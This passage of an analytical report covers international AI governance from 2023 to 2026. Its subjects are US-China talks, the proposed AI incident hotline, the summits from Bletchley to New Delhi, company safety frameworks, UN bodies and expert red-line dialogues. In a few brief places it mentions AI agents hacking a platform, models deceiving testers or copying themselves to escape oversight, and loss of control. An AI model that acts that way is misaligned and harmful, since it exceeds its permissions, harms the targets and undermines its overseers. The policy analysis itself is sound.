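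Hatz accepts these differences but thinks the comparison is still useful, partly because it can show which policies would fail if governments copied them. That seems right about participation. The critics give good reasons not to copy the NPT's inspections, but a rule that lets any one of 44 states block a treaty would be just as risky for AI as it was for nuclear tests.

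## Official talks between the United States and China

The United States and China have never negotiated a treaty on advanced AI, so neither has had to decide whether to block one. Their officials have discussed AI risks on and off since May 2024. The results so far are the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, a planned direct line for AI incidents, and an understanding on military AI that is missing from China's published account of the Shenzhen meeting.

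### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The first official talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Biden and Xi agreed to them in San Francisco. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American team. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese team, with support from the agencies for science, economic planning, industry and the internet, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about limits on their purchases of chips. Afterwards the Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive", but the two sides issued no joint statement and started no joint project.

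MacCarthy and Schonander write that the conversation drifted into politics and trade because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society finds instead that both sides relied on generalists. That seems closer to the truth, since the two men who led the American team came from bodies that coordinate policy and don't test models. But the delegations did want different things. Geopolitechs describes the American approach as a specialized conversation about risk, whereas the Chinese foreign ministry treated AI as one part of steadying the whole relationship, much as it had treated climate talks. Chip controls were a relevant subject for officials with that brief.

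The two governments later agreed to hold a second round, but it never took place under Biden, and the arrangement lapsed when Trump took office. Asia Society attributes this mainly to the fact that diplomats and White House aides ran the talks, rather than institutions with lasting technical work to do. That explains why the talks were easy to drop, but not fully why nobody resumed them, since a new administration that wanted them could have sent different people. According to Geopolitechs, the Trump administration was lukewarm about AI safety talks at first and concentrated on chips.

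Biden and Xi's statement in Lima in November 2024 was more concrete, and was the first in which leaders of the two countries jointly affirmed human control over nuclear weapons. Each president already wanted this for his own country, so the statement was a parallel declaration rather than a bargain. If China secretly gave a computer control of a missile force, the United States would have no reason to do the same, and would probably want its own officers to be even more careful.

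The promise required no concessions from either side, so it probably changed very little about how either country runs its nuclear forces. An officer who makes the final decision may still be relying on an AI system that has mistaken a flock of birds for incoming missiles. The statement also does not cover conventional weapons.

### From Mythos to the Beijing summit

MacCarthy and Schonander date the revival of the talks to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown flaws in software and that the company would not release it to the public. Anthropic let selected organizations use Mythos to repair their own systems. The group grew to 150 organizations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Chinese officials learned that an American company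 had a powerful hacking tool and that China would not get to use it for defence.

Bessent mentioned Mythos when he discussed AI on CNBC during the Beijing summit in May. He called the model a "step function jump", predicted similar jumps from OpenAI and Google within months, and said that "the two A.I. superpowers are going to start talking".

Trump was less sure, telling Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails but that it was hard to put them in place while the two countries were competing. A few sentences later in the interview, which Geopolitechs reprints, he said "we want to have some guardrails". American policy for the rest of the year broadly reflected both remarks.

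On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, announced that the two presidents had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The American government had still issued no statement of its own on the dialogue when Asia Society published its analysis that summer. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May opened with a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and Xi's planned visit to Washington. Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* found the same pattern across the summit, with Washington promoting deals and Beijing promoting a doctrine.

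Asia Society takes the American silence as an early sign that Washington was less ready for the talks. The silence may also have suited Trump, who had just said on television that guardrails and competition don't go together. Either way, the United States could have dropped the talks that summer without breaking any published promise.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

Relations over AI got worse before the next meeting. On 8 September three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to train their models on the answers of American models. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew about this. China called the accusation groundless.

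The talks went ahead anyway on 20 September, when Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng, who runs China's trade negotiations, at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Bessent told journalists afterwards that the dialogue was now established and that the two sides might meet again in two months. Bessent had also proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how this would work.

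China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the countries' first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Foreign ministry officials had led the Chinese side at the earlier talks in Geneva, but the officials who negotiate tariffs now handled the AI talks.

One clear advantage of this arrangement is that the officials already knew each other and had reasons to keep meeting, since the New York meeting was the eighth round of these trade consultations. But MacCarthy and Schonander had advised keeping AI safety well away from export controls, which is harder when the same two officials are responsible for both AI and trade. A negotiator who wants a concession on chips or soybeans can slow down the AI talks to get it.

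Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments published lists of what they had agreed. The American wording below comes from the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit, as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Chinese wording comes from *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

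| Subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Direct line | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The two versions are otherwise almost identical, so officials had evidently worked on the wording together. But the White House also announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Berkowitz reported. The term doesn't appear in the Chinese ministry's list or in Xinhua's later English reports of remarks by Guo, Foreign Minister Wang Yi and Xi. China may have agreed only that Trump could use whatever term he preferred.

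This does no harm while everyone knows that SI means AI, but it could do some in an emergency. If a mediocre model shut down a power station, an American official might reasonably wonder whether that was an "SI incident", while a Chinese official would be sure it was an AI incident.

AI is seventh of the eight items on the Chinese list. The two militaries separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs but noted that analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. According to The Straits Times, Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

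Chinese officials soon described larger ambitions. Asked on 28 September whether a dialogue between two countries was enough to govern AI worldwide, Guo said the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that on 23 October Wang Yi told two American visitors that China and the United States should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards". These positions are hard to combine, because if the two countries drafted the world's rules themselves, the UN would be left to approve them.

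### Bessent's agenda and the Shenzhen meeting

In April, Bessent had said the real threat to AI safety was letting another nation help set the global standard. Wang Yi was proposing almost exactly that. Bessent, who by then led the American side of the talks, said in a speech in New York on 10 November that he expected the two governments to compare how they test their most capable models ahead of release and how they make sure that people stay in charge of decisions. He added that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China.

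Bessent can defend both positions, because governments that compare their methods can still set their own rules, and he never offered China a vote on American ones. But testing before release is central to most safety standards, including the American order of June 2026. If American officials adopted a Chinese test because it was better than theirs, China would have helped to shape the American standard, whatever Bessent called the process. His April position therefore holds only if the exchange has little effect on American practice, which would give the United States little reason to take part.

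Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department announced its rule against renting computing power to Chinese companies. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) treated this as an agreement to establish guardrails, which is more than the quoted words support. According to the same report, Trump said that day that he opposed strong regulation of SI and would not allow it.

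China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI. In it, Xi called for more communication and coordination on safety risks and said AI should always remain under human control. The article does not mention military decisions.

The understanding on military AI therefore rests largely on what Bessent told CNBC the next day, and AsiaOne quotes him describing it in two ways. Besides the promise about launching major operations, he said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. A drone that chose its own target during a battle would break this second, broader promise but might not break the first.

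Xi's sentence does not contradict Bessent, and China may have preferred a general principle to a military one. Still, the evidence is weaker than for Lima, where the White House published the wording as an official summary of what both presidents had affirmed. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen that same day. Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) includes a promise of talks on reducing nuclear risks but no mention of AI. The three presidents thus passed up an obvious opportunity to bring Russia into the Lima statement, which American officials had wanted to do for years.

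It is also unclear whether the promised November session took place. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date for it separate from the summit, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, but neither Xinhua's account nor his reported remarks afterwards mention a separate session. The governments kept their promise if a conversation between the presidents counts as the November "exchange", but neither had reported a working meeting of specialists by the end of the summit. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

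### What the incident channel lacks

The direct line is the most practical result of the talks, but it is still mostly an intention. EconoTimes points out that neither government has said publicly who would staff it, which incidents should be reported, or what either side should do after an alert.

These details determine whether the line would be useful. In July 2026 a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. If the next target were a similar platform in China, OpenAI would first have to notice the attack and tell the American government. This can take months. Australia learned in September about a break-in that had happened in June. An official in Washington would then have to decide, without an agreed scale of severity, whether the attack was serious enough to report, and would need to know whom to call in Beijing.

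After a Chinese official took the call, someone would have to judge whether the attack looked like a runaway program or an American intelligence operation, and someone more senior would have to hold off any retaliation in the meantime. No published rule would require either of them to call back.

According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche thinks that without shared criteria one side could misread a technical accident as an attack. A government could also use the line to pass off a real attack as an accident. To be believed, the caller might have to hand over records of what the model had done, and those records could reveal how capable it was. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited technical information that gives away nothing sensitive. That would be easy to agree on, but it might not convince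 a suspicious listener.

Earlier direct lines between the two countries have been unreliable. Lim and Kok write that after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Both governments need named people who are on duty and have orders to answer, because a better telephone would not have solved that problem.

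Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University is more hopeful, and says the line could become the first arrangement between the two countries specifically for AI crises. He wants designated contacts, a way of classifying incidents, and emergency procedures. He thinks the governments could agree to these without trusting each other's long-term aims, as long as they accept that they share some weaknesses. This is a good argument for the line. His list could also help test whether the governments are serious, since they could name the contacts within a week if they wanted to.

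The plan also lacks private-sector involvement, as Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, told Lim and Kok. A developer will usually know about an accident before its government does, so a line that connects only governments will deliver the news late unless each country also requires its developers to report quickly. California's law and the European Code already call for such reports, but even the Code's shortest deadline, two days, would be slow if an agent were still loose in another country's network.

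### Expertise without authority

Asia Society attributes these gaps mainly to a bureaucratic problem it calls the "expertise-authority gap". It finds that in both countries, the people who know how to test advanced models have little power, while those with power can't test them.

| Task | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | CAISI, and the Energy Department's laboratories for nuclear risks | Research institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory |
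| Judging threats to national security | The National Security Agency and other security agencies | The ministries of state security and public security, and the military |
| Controlling releases | No agency with clear authority | The Cyberspace Administration, through registration |
| Talking to the other side | The Treasury and the State Department | The foreign and commerce ministries |
| Reaching the president | Bessent | Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff |

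CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, can make recommendations but has no power to forbid anything, and companies let it test their models voluntarily. The National Security Agency has far more influence in Washington and considerable expertise in AI, but part of its job is breaking into foreign networks, which makes it an awkward choice for the early meetings. Trump listens to Bessent, who has a long-standing interest in AI. But the Treasury has not traditionally had a major role in AI policy, and Asia Society expects his small staff to be stretched.

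China's diplomats are in a similar position. The foreign ministry can speak about principles, but it lacks the technical staff to assess a model and the rank to give orders to the security ministries or the army. It relies heavily on outside experts, including Xue Lan's institute at Tsinghua. China's nearest equivalent to CAISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025 as a network of existing institutes. It doesn't test models itself, but several of its members do. One of them, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has been on an American export blacklist since 2025, so CAISI could not easily invite it to compare findings.

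China's Cyberspace Administration can hold up a public AI service by refusing to register it, whereas the American order of June 2026 disclaims any such power. If the two governments agreed that models should pass a certain hacking test before release, China would have an agency that could enforce the rule but perhaps not one that could run the test well. The United States could run the test well but would lack an agency to enforce the rule.

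Suspicion also hinders technical exchange. Chinese researchers argue that they can't assess a model's safety without access to it, but in Washington this sounds like a request for American technology. For example, Amodei refused to let a Chinese think tank use Mythos, and he had good reason to refuse even though the request may have been sincere.

Asia Society suggests that bureaucratic weakness may be a more immediate obstacle than mistrust. This is right when governments need expert institutions to decide whether a model is dangerous, or whether an accident is serious enough for a telephone call. The lack of such institutions didn't matter for the Lima statement, because the two presidents could agree to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons without measuring anything.

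But the institutions are weak partly because the governments have wanted them that way. Trump could give CAISI more money and a clearer role, but he has let several agencies compete for control. Asia Society hopes the talks themselves will push both sides to build what is missing. It expects this to take at least one to two years, and developers will have released several generations of models by then.

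### How much to ask of the talks

MacCarthy and Schonander favor only a technical exchange, with no trading of concessions, and would postpone red lines until the two sides trust each other more. The industry analyst Paul Triolo wants a "crisis management mechanism", with red lines on cyber operations, biological threats, military escalation, model theft, and use by outside groups. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, would go further and negotiate limits on AI development itself.

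In July, MacCarthy and Schonander thought Triolo's plan exceeded what anyone could reasonably hope for in the next phase. Two months later, the governments agreed to set up an incident channel, which is part of that plan. In November, Bessent reported an understanding on military AI, another of Triolo's subjects. Triolo was right about what the governments would be willing to discuss, but MacCarthy and Schonander were right about the form the results would take, since both are statements of intention that required no concessions from either side.

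The channel also makes it harder to postpone agreeing on red lines. Officials can't decide when to use it until they have agreed what counts as a serious incident, and a list of serious incidents is close to a list of things that neither country should let its AI do. The governments could begin with a short list that includes an agent escaping into the other country's networks and the theft of a dangerous model's weights. They would also need a general clause for incidents nobody had thought of, since the old health regulations lacked one and failed with SARS.

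McGuire's proposal faces much bigger obstacles. He would tighten export controls at the same time, and argues that this would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety". The events of November give his argument some support, because the new chip rule did not stop Xi from meeting Trump three days later and calling for more coordination on AI. But nobody had asked Xi for anything that would slow Chinese laboratories down. Xi would find it much harder to accept a limit on Chinese models from a government that was also cutting off their computing power, since the two measures together would look like a plan to keep China behind.

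A limit would also need inspectors or another means of verification, and an American president willing to accept it. Trump ruled out strong regulation on the day of the summit. For now, the modest exchange is the only one of the three proposals that both governments have said they want, and even that needs participants who can explain how they test a model.

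## Summits and United Nations bodies

The United States and China first agreed on a text about the dangers of frontier AI in November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, along with 26 other countries. Their officials met in Geneva six months later. Since the Bletchley meeting, governments have held three more AI summits, several conferences on military AI, and votes and meetings at the United Nations. Both powers attended most of these, but in several cases only one of them signed.

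### Bletchley and Seoul

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the European Union and 28 countries, including China, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and acknowledged that people might fail to control such systems.

Signatories to the declaration agreed to much less than its warnings might suggest. They would identify shared risks, support research, and build their own policies, which could differ by country. An early result was an interim scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, which a group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had produced by the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024.

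China attended the ministers' meeting at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit but did not sign the ministers' statement, though it could have. The British government's account, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, confirms that Chinese officials took part in the discussions but gives no reason for the missing signature. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, says that China refrained from signing the Seoul Declaration, which is a little misleading. Ten countries and the EU issued that declaration after an online leaders' meeting the day before, and according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, the hosts had invited China only to the ministers' meeting.

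The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) was more demanding than the Bletchley text. In it, 27 countries and the EU recognized that governments should promote credible outside testing of frontier models that could pose severe risks. For example, a model might help a terrorist group make chemical or biological weapons, or escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to define thresholds at which a model's risk would be severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris.

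### Paris and New Delhi

The AI Action Summit took place in Paris in February 2025, less than nine months later. Its main text, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), contains no thresholds and has one short paragraph on trust and safety. That paragraph praises the two earlier summits, notes the voluntary commitments from Seoul, and promises to keep addressing the risks AI poses to "information integrity". The rest of the statement is mostly about access, jobs, energy and development.

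China signed this time, and the United States and Britain refused. News reports usually put the number of signatory countries at about 60, but the published list has 57 countries, excluding a duplicate entry for Estonia. It also includes organizations such as UNESCO and the company Hugging Face.

Britain apparently refused to sign the statement because it found the text too weak, while the United States objected to the direction of the whole effort. The British minister Twycross (2025) wrote to a member of the House of Lords that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal properly with the harder questions about national security. The American government gave no formal reasons, as the Law Gazette noted, but Vance attacked heavy regulation in his speech at the summit. The statement also supported a new UN scientific panel and a UN dialogue on AI governance, which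 the Trump administration would later oppose or distrust.

A year later, both signed a text that was weaker still. The New Delhi summit in February 2026 was the fourth in the series and the first in the global South, according to *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026). The summit's declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026) now has the support of 90 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, as well as the EU and a UN agency for farming. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety" or "risk". Its section on "secure and trusted AI" recognizes the importance of security and industry-led measures, and mentions a shared collection of tools and benchmarks that anyone may use.

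Britain's acceptance of the New Delhi text is hard to explain if it refused the Paris text for having too little on security. American behaviour is easier to explain, because the New Delhi text does not mention the UN panel, includes a promise to respect national sovereignty, and contains no requests that American officials had objected to.

The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) contrasts India's focus on development with the first three summits' emphasis on frontier risks. The official texts suggest that the change came one summit earlier, at the third. In the table, the number of countries excludes the EU, and "risk" includes "risks".

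| Text | Countries | United States | China | Uses of "risk" | Most specific promise on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 | Signed | Signed | 18 | Each country will build policies and tests suited to the risks |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | 27 | Signed | Did not sign | 22 | Proposals for thresholds of severe risk before the next summit |
| Paris, 2025 | 57 | Did not sign | Signed | 1 | More work on risks to information integrity |
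| New Delhi, 2026 | 90 | Signed | Signed | 0 | None |

The later texts are shorter, but not by nearly enough to explain the fall. Word counts are a crude measure because a text could discuss danger in other terms. The later texts do not do so, and they no longer mention biological weapons or loss of control.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

Companies made the most specific promises of the series. On the first day of the Seoul summit, 16 developers from the United States, China, Europe, the Middle East and elsewhere agreed to voluntary commitments. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each would test its frontier models for severe risks, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and explain what it would do if a model reached them. If nothing could bring the risk back below the threshold, the company would not develop or release the model.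 Each company also promised that, before the Paris summit, it would publish a framework explaining these measures.

MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai had also signed up just before the Paris summit, which brought the number of Chinese signatories to three.

The Midas Project (2025), which monitors AI companies, found that most of the 16 original companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had missed the deadline for at least part of the promise. The count had improved by December 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the American nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models, lists 12 published frameworks from the 20 signatories. The record varies by where the companies are based.

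| Base | Signatories | Published a framework by December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 9 |
| China | 3 | 0 |
| Elsewhere | 6 | 3 |

The two American companies missing from METR's list are IBM and Inflection AI. Mistral AI, Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi are missing too, although Samsung has published a framework for AI that runs on devices. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), none of the three Chinese signatories had published a safety framework either, but the problem was not specific to China.

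Only eight of the 12 published frameworks include conditions for halting a model's development, and nine include conditions for halting its release. So fewer than half of the 20 companies had publicly explained when they would stop building a model, which was their strictest commitment.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the 12 documents in much more detail, scoring each on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores don't simply mean that the criteria were impossible to meet.

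AI companies still deserve some allowance, since airlines and nuclear plants had decades to develop their practices. The study also graded documents rather than conduct, and a company might be more or less careful than its framework suggests. But the weak points matter for any shared standard. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as serious as a pause, and some had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification.

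Several companies also measure their risk relative to competitors. They could all loosen their standards together, because each new release makes the next one look less dangerous. A risky model released by a company outside the commitments can have the same effect on the signatories.

Governments are partly to blame for the vagueness. Under the Seoul commitments, companies were to set thresholds with input from their home governments where appropriate, and to follow any international agreements those governments had joined. Ministers were supposed to develop proposals for thresholds during the same months. The Paris statement contained no shared thresholds, so companies had little to follow except their own judgment.

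### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly's resolutions are the best evidence of what nearly universal participation produces, because all 193 members can vote on them. In 2024 the Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote. The United States led the March resolution, which encouraged countries to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. China led the July resolution, on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. Each power supported the other's resolution. Neither resolution is binding, covers military uses, or sets a test that models must pass.

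That September, members agreed in the Global Digital Compact to start a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI governance. The Assembly created both in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals. They assess evidence for governments in a yearly report, which is not supposed to include policy recommendations.

The United States opposed even this panel. In February 2026 the Assembly approved its members by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay casting the only other vote against. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The same month, the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration. It was evidently willing to join a very broad text as long as the text gave no international body a continuing role.

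Two of the panel's 40 members are American and two are Chinese, so the vote did not keep Americans out of the work. A scientific panel can do a good deal without a government's support if that country's scientists take part. Tanner and colleagues have already used a UN panel estimate of how the world's largest AI supercomputers are divided between the United States, China and everyone else. But a panel without official American support will find it harder to get confidential information about American models, which are the ones it most needs to understand.

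The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva in July 2026. The UN General Assembly had designed it to end with a summary by its chairs rather than an agreement, so governments didn't have to decide whether to sign anything. This makes the dialogue easy to attend and gives a hearing to smaller countries, which summit hosts often didn't invite. But without an agreement, the dialogue can't settle disagreements about what a standard should require. The next one is due in New York in 2027.

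### Conferences on military AI

The AI summits and the UN panel deal with civilian uses of AI, and the Paris statement says this of the Paris summit and earlier ones. Military AI has separate conferences, called REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain). At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a modest call for responsible use.

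About 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in September 2024, but China, despite its earlier support, did not. According to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* (2024), India and Israel also attended without signing, and the organizers had excluded Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine.

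The Blueprint said that humans, not AI, should make the key decisions about using nuclear weapons. Fortune's headline, *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), was therefore easy to misread. The Blueprint was nonbinding and covered much more than nuclear weapons, and two months after China refused to sign it, Xi affirmed the nuclear principle with Biden in Lima. China must have objected to something else in the Blueprint, or to how the conference produced it.

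At the Paris AI summit, a separate text called for limits on fully autonomous weapons and for human oversight in war. *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* reports that only 26 of 60 countries agreed to it, and that the United States and Britain did not. At the third REAIM conference, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed its principles. For the first time, both the United States and China did not endorse the conference's text, though both had endorsed the less demanding call issued in The Hague.

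### Do more signatures mean weaker words?

This record appears to strongly support the claim that wider participation dilutes safety content. The text from the ministers in Seoul has the fewest signatories and is the most specific, while the New Delhi text has the most signatories and contains the least about danger.

Bletchley and Seoul provide the fairest comparison, because they took place six months apart, Britain helped to host both, and the invitation lists were nearly the same. China, Brazil and Ireland signed at Bletchley but not at Seoul. Mexico and New Zealand signed at Seoul but not at Bletchley, although New Zealand later joined the Bletchley text. The Seoul statement, which China didn't sign, went further on testing and thresholds. But the Seoul meeting could build on Bletchley, and the British release doesn't record whether China asked for weaker wording. China may have declined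 to sign for another reason after the text was finished.

Broad participation is a poor explanation for the lack of thresholds in the Paris statement, since a smaller group would have been just as free to drop its commitment. Of the 27 countries that wanted thresholds in Seoul, 21 signed the Paris statement without them. Those 21 could have published thresholds in a separate text, as 26 countries did with their principles on military AI. But the new host had different priorities, the American government had changed, and apparently nobody else cared enough to insist.

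Weak texts may attract signatures as well as result from them. The United States refused the Paris text and then accepted the one from New Delhi, which had less substance. The military conferences also fit this explanation, since China left when the text became more detailed.

The Bletchley summit showed that a group including the United States and China can describe a danger plainly, even a catastrophic one, though such a group has more trouble agreeing on what to do about it. Adding countries, or trying to persuade them to join, mainly weakens the obligations in an agreement, so the usual claim that it dilutes the whole agreement is too broad. Organizers can reasonably invite everyone if they want both powers to recognize a risk, but they should probably begin with fewer countries if they want to decide when a company must stop training a model.

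### How a standard spreads

Supporters of wide participation can reply that a strong text is no use if only the group that wrote it adopts it. The Seoul commitments are a good test of this because the Chinese government never signed the accompanying ministers' statement.

Two more Chinese companies joined the Seoul commitments in 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* points to a Carnegie article on how a separate set of Chinese industry commitments mirrors the Seoul ones. The article's title names DeepSeek, which did not sign in Seoul. At Sanders's panel in April 2026, Xue Lan said that Chinese companies had signed an updated version of their commitments at a conference in Shanghai the previous year.

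By late 2025, none of the three Chinese companies that signed the original text had published the framework it required. Mistral AI, Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute also failed to publish theirs, although their governments (France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates) had signed the ministers' statement. China's absence from that statement therefore does not seem to explain the Chinese companies' failure to publish.

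Domestic law probably has more influence. According to Stelling and colleagues, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own published framework, and companies that follow the European Code must submit their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. A voluntary idea from Seoul became part of binding rules in two places without a treaty or China's participation. One weakness of the California law is that a vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one, so a cautious lawyer may advise a company to write as little as possible.

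The norm of human control over nuclear weapons also spread beyond the states that wrote it. China accepted it in Lima soon after refusing the Blueprint that contained it. But both examples concern rules that states can adopt without giving up much. No limit on AI development has similarly spread to a power that had no part in it.

### Why the efforts remain fragmented

In Pekingnology's transcript, Xue Lan calls these efforts fragmented and blames this partly on the speed of the technology. He also says that the uncertainty of AI risks makes it hard for people to see what lies ahead, and that geopolitics makes it very hard for the major AI countries to design effective safeguards together.

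The record supports all three reasons to some extent. Ministers in Seoul said they needed more data on highly capable AI agents, and companies kept releasing models while the ministers waited for thresholds. Rivalry between the United States and China helps explain why one or both stayed out of several texts. It doesn't explain why Britain refused to sign in Paris, or why friendly countries stopped pursuing the thresholds.

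The way the summits work is another reason, which Xue did not mention. Each host chooses a new theme, and no permanent staff are responsible for following up on last year's promises. The theme has therefore changed from frontier safety to "action" to "impact" in under three years. Zeng Yi, the other Chinese expert on the panel, argued that scientists and governments already had enough consensus and now needed practical steps.

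Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. The summit could begin with the thresholds that ministers hoped to have ready for Paris.

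## Exchanges between experts

Chinese and Western scientists proposed thresholds for severe AI risk two months before ministers in Seoul promised to work on them. The scientists met in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024 and agreed on "red lines", things that developers should never let an AI system do, such as copying itself without permission or helping someone build weapons of mass destruction. They agreed quickly, probably because none of them could commit a government to anything.

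Meetings like this continued during the two years without official talks, and the number of unofficial dialogues grew. Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that works on AI safety, counted 12 between China and the West, according to ChinaTalk. China-US Focus reports that official talks tend to get stuck on sanctions and technology restrictions. Experts can avoid some of these disputes and focus on technical questions, such as how a model might deceive its testers.

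### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The Beijing meeting was the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University started the series. Each meeting ends with a signed statement. The first four rows below are based on IDAIS' records, and the last is based on Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), which includes the full London statement.

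| Meeting | Signatories included | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| Near Oxford, 31 October 2023 | The four founders; Max Tegmark; Zeng Yi | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing, 10–11 March 2024 | The founders; Geoffrey Hinton; Xue Lan; Zhang Peng, head of Zhipu AI | Red lines on self-copying, self-improvement, power-seeking, deception, weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks |
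| Venice, 5–8 September 2024 | Bengio, Yao, Russell and Hinton; Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland; Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu AI | Emergency agreements between states, safety guarantees from developers, and research on verification |
| Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025 | The founders; Hinton; Sam Bowman of Anthropic; Zhu Yibo, co-founder of the developer StepFun | Compulsory safety checks, red lines that outsiders can verify, and systems designed to be safe from the start |
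| London, 17–19 April 2026 | The founders | Joint action against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

In Beijing and Shanghai, the scientists also presented their statements to senior Chinese officials and company executives. IDAIS reports that the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm", but organizers like to report enthusiasm, and officials can express it without committing to anything. The access itself is more impressive. During the Shanghai conference in July 2025, Hinton discussed AI safety privately with Chinese officials, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. At the same conference, Zheng Nanning, an expert who had briefed China's Politburo on AI that April, warned that people could lose control of AI that improves itself.

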